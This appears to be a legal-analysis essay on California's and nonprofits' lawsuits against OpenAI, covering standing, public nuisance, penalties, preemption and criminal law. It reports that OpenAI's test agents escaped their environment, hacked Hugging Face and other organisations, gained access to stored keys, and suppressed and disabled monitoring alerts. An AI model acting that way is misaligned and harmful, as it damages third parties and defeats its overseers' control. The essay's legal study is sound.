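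The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property themselves. An unrelated California Supreme Court decision, *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), may help them. The court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because the group had spent staff time responding to an insurer policy that threatened the group's mission. An organization that diverted staff to respond to AI incidents could make a similar argument, provided it had not spent the time just to prepare the lawsuit.

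The companies could also win on grounds unrelated to federal power. California judges may decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. Deciding whether five of the world's largest AI developers may train their next models would clearly require both.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by September. He served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the same San Francisco court.

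Bonta would not accept that the attack was a freak event. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out cyberattacks by themselves.
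2. It knew that the models behave unpredictably and may deceive or destroy to finish a task.
3. It deliberately removed safeguards for its tests.
4. It ran the tests in an environment the agents could break out of, and missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that they had done so.

Each of these points concerns a decision by people at OpenAI. If Bonta can prove them, he doesn't need a theory of what the agents wanted or why. The claims that the models are unpredictable and that the attack was foreseeable are in some tension, but a lion's keeper can foresee that leaving the cage open is dangerous without knowing whom the lion will attack.

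Bonta also says that OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The warnings support his claim that the company knew the risk, and the assurances are the basis for his claim of deception. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

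### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents. Agents reached RubyGems, a repository of code that many applications depend on, as well as the Wikimedia Foundation, a German site called DseWiki and Australian government websites. They also gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

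The number 80 is hard to interpret because Bonta paraphrases OpenAI's admission, and the definition of loss of control that OpenAI used is not public. An agent that reached a forbidden website for a minute might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, a company that lost control dozens of times would struggle to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable. SB 53's loss-of-control clause covers only deaths and injuries, so a developer could also lose control 80 times without having to report any of those incidents under that clause.

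Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The lawsuit gives him stronger tools, because his lawyers can question OpenAI's employees under oath and ask a judge to order it to produce records. If it goes far enough, the public may learn more about these incidents from the case than from any of the reporting laws.

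### Why Bonta used old laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials stop a nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but Bonta can also win without proving a breach.

The older laws have a large advantage in a dispute over federal power because neither singles out AI. The White House framework and section 121 of the Great American AI Act both target laws written specifically for AI, so the suit could probably continue even if Congress adopted either approach. The suit also leaves the Justice Department's task force with no AI statute to challenge.

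Bonta's public statements use the language of product safety. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as demanding that innovation follow the law "no matter the product or the company". But he did not bring a product liability claim, probably because OpenAI had not sold the experimental model to anyone.

Public nuisance avoids that problem, though Bonta has to show harm to a right the public shares. OpenAI could argue that its agents committed a series of separate intrusions against private organizations. California's best answer may be its lead paint litigation. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court accepted that lead paint inside private homes was a public nuisance, comparing housing to essential community resources such as water and electricity. A court could plausibly add the internet to that list. The paint companies had also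 promoted a product they knew was dangerous, which resembles Bonta's claim about what OpenAI knew.

Bonta must also show that there is still conduct for a court to stop. OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Bonta can cite the company's own statements and research in reply. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models on September 25 but resumed it on October 1.

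### What California could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices he calls unlawful and to remove the danger. He also asks for restitution, the company's profits from those practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

The size of the penalty depends on what the judge counts:

- If each of about 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 together.
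- If each of the roughly 17,600 steps in the Hugging Face attack is a violation, they would owe $88 million.
- If each misleading statement to a customer counts, the total could be much higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications.

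Even $88 million is only about 0.01% of OpenAI's reported valuation of more than $850 billion. Penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. The claim for profits may also yield little, since it's hard to say what OpenAI earned from testing a model it never sold.

The court order would matter far more than a damages verdict because it would control how a laboratory works, which makes it much closer to regulation. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to disconnect its test computers from the internet or to have staff watch the agents at all times. The order would bind only one company, and only after a trial or settlement. Still, a California judge would be deciding how a frontier developer tests its models, which advocates of federal control over AI development want to prevent.

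### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. OpenAI's public response to the suit did not mention federal authority.

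Arguing that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak legal defense. American courts have accepted since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, that an entire industry can be careless. The argument works better as a case for industry-wide rules instead of a lawsuit against one company. It also supports the nonprofits' contention that no major developer can control its systems.

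If OpenAI later argued that states have no authority over the subject, that argument would be hard to reconcile with Pusateri's offer to develop standards with a state official and the company's September statement that states should act until Congress does. Neither the offer nor the statement would legally prevent the company from arguing preemption, because its lawyers can raise a defense that its spokesmen never mentioned.

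### No preemption defense so far

Public reports through early December mention no filing in either California suit that raises preemption or national security, no attempt to move either case to federal court, and no Justice Department filing. As late as November 23, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered Bonta's own account of his suit.

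This silence is almost no evidence of whether the defenses would succeed. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's response to Bonta was not due before mid-December. The Justice Department can state the federal government's interests in a state court, and it moved to join xAI's suit over Colorado's AI Act 15 days after xAI filed it. Bonta's suit was 19 days old on December 5, but the department may be waiting to see what OpenAI argues.

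Moving Bonta's case to federal court would be difficult. A defendant usually can't do so just because it plans to raise a federal defense such as preemption. It also can't use the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. The oil companies in the Boulder climate case tried to move that lawsuit and failed, which is why Colorado's courts ruled on preemption first. OpenAI would have a better chance if it had run the July tests under the direction of a federal agency, since federal law lets people who act under federal officers move cases, but it has not claimed that it did. A state judge will therefore probably be the first to consider any argument that loss of control is a matter for the federal government, although the US Supreme Court could eventually review the ruling.

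### Criminal law in Arizona

Arizona, one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on users, has also opened a criminal investigation.

Criminal law is the part of the police power that states use most, but it is poorly suited to an escaped agent. Most hacking crimes require that someone intended the break-in, or at least knew about it. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the July attack, and the company did not connect the attack to its agents until it was over. Arizona's computer tampering statute could avoid this problem because part of it covers recklessly disrupting computer services. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it, which is close to what Bonta alleges. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt and show that some of the conduct or its results occurred in Arizona.

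Classifying an incident as a national-security matter would not obviously prevent Arizona from prosecuting it. States and the federal government both have laws against hacking, and each may prosecute the same conduct. *Nelson* left states free to punish sabotage, and after *Garcia*, the Kansas identity-theft case, a possible conflict with federal priorities would not be enough to block an Arizona prosecution.

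### The federal security response

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, but public reports describe no federal charges and no enforcement action against OpenAI by the FBI, CAISI or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The White House responded to AI risk more generally, with the voluntary accord in September and the Super Intelligence Force in October. Neither required OpenAI to do anything about the model behind the attack.

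It would be easy to conclude that federal officials do not regard loss of control as a security matter, but they may have had other reasons to stay quiet:

- The FBI seldom announces an investigation before it makes an arrest, so it could be investigating now.
- The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, which raises the same difficulty that Arizona faces.
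- CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies but has little power to order a private AI company to do anything.
- CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which was not known to have escaped. There is no public report that the department used them against OpenAI after the July attack, and OpenAI stopped using the research model voluntarily. This suggests that officials reacted more strongly to the risk of people misusing a model than to a model that had already acted without human direction. The evidence is imperfect, because Fable 5 was available to customers abroad and OpenAI's research model was not, so there was much less to restrict. VandeHei's report that the administration has secretly pulled back several unreleased models is another reason for caution.

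The intrusions into Australian government systems also gave the State Department a reason to be involved, since an American company's software entering a friendly government's computers obviously affects foreign relations. But Bonta is asking a judge to make an American company stop breaking into other people's computers, not to criticize or negotiate with Australia, and it is hard to see how that would interfere with American diplomacy.

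### Why the two California suits are different tests

Both suits are in the same court and rely on the same statute, but they would test federal authority in very different ways. Bonta's suit concerns past harm to victims he can name. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and he objects to how it ran particular tests. A judge could rule for him without deciding how much risk the country should accept from AI, because no federal policy favors letting test agents break into other companies' computers. After *Hencely*, the Bagram bombing case, an argument that national security blocks this suit would be very weak.

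The nonprofits want a judge to stop work at five companies to prevent harm that has mostly not occurred. Such an order would affect customers in every state, and probably the armed forces, which use some of these companies' models. It would also directly conflict with the president's stated policy of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that one state would choose the acceptable level of risk for everyone applies fully here, and so does the concern about China, since Chinese laboratories would continue their work. A defendant could cite *Garamendi* on the president's role in foreign policy and use Suncor's argument that one state's law can't settle an inherently interstate dispute.

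I still doubt that the Constitution alone would bar the nonprofits' claim. *Medellín* suggests that the president's policy alone cannot displace state law. A court that barred the claim would also have to explain why a state may close a dangerous chemical plant but not a dangerous laboratory. But if the argument for exclusive federal authority could defeat any state action on loss of control, it could defeat an order to stop frontier development.

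A judge may never rule on the question of federal power. The nonprofits could lose because they suffered no harm of their own, or because the judge thinks the decision belongs to a legislature. OpenAI could also settle with California, as Character.AI settled the *Garcia* chatbot case before an appeals court could review it.

The difference between the suits also depends partly on how much Bonta asks for. Although he rejects the language of rogue AI, he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports his claim that a future loss of control could endanger anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. These passages make the case seem more urgent, but they also supply the first premise of the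 argument for federal control, that the danger threatens the whole nation. Bonta doesn't need that premise if he asks only for better containment and honest statements about it, but if he used it to seek a halt to OpenAI's most advanced training, his suit would face many of the same objections as the nonprofits'.
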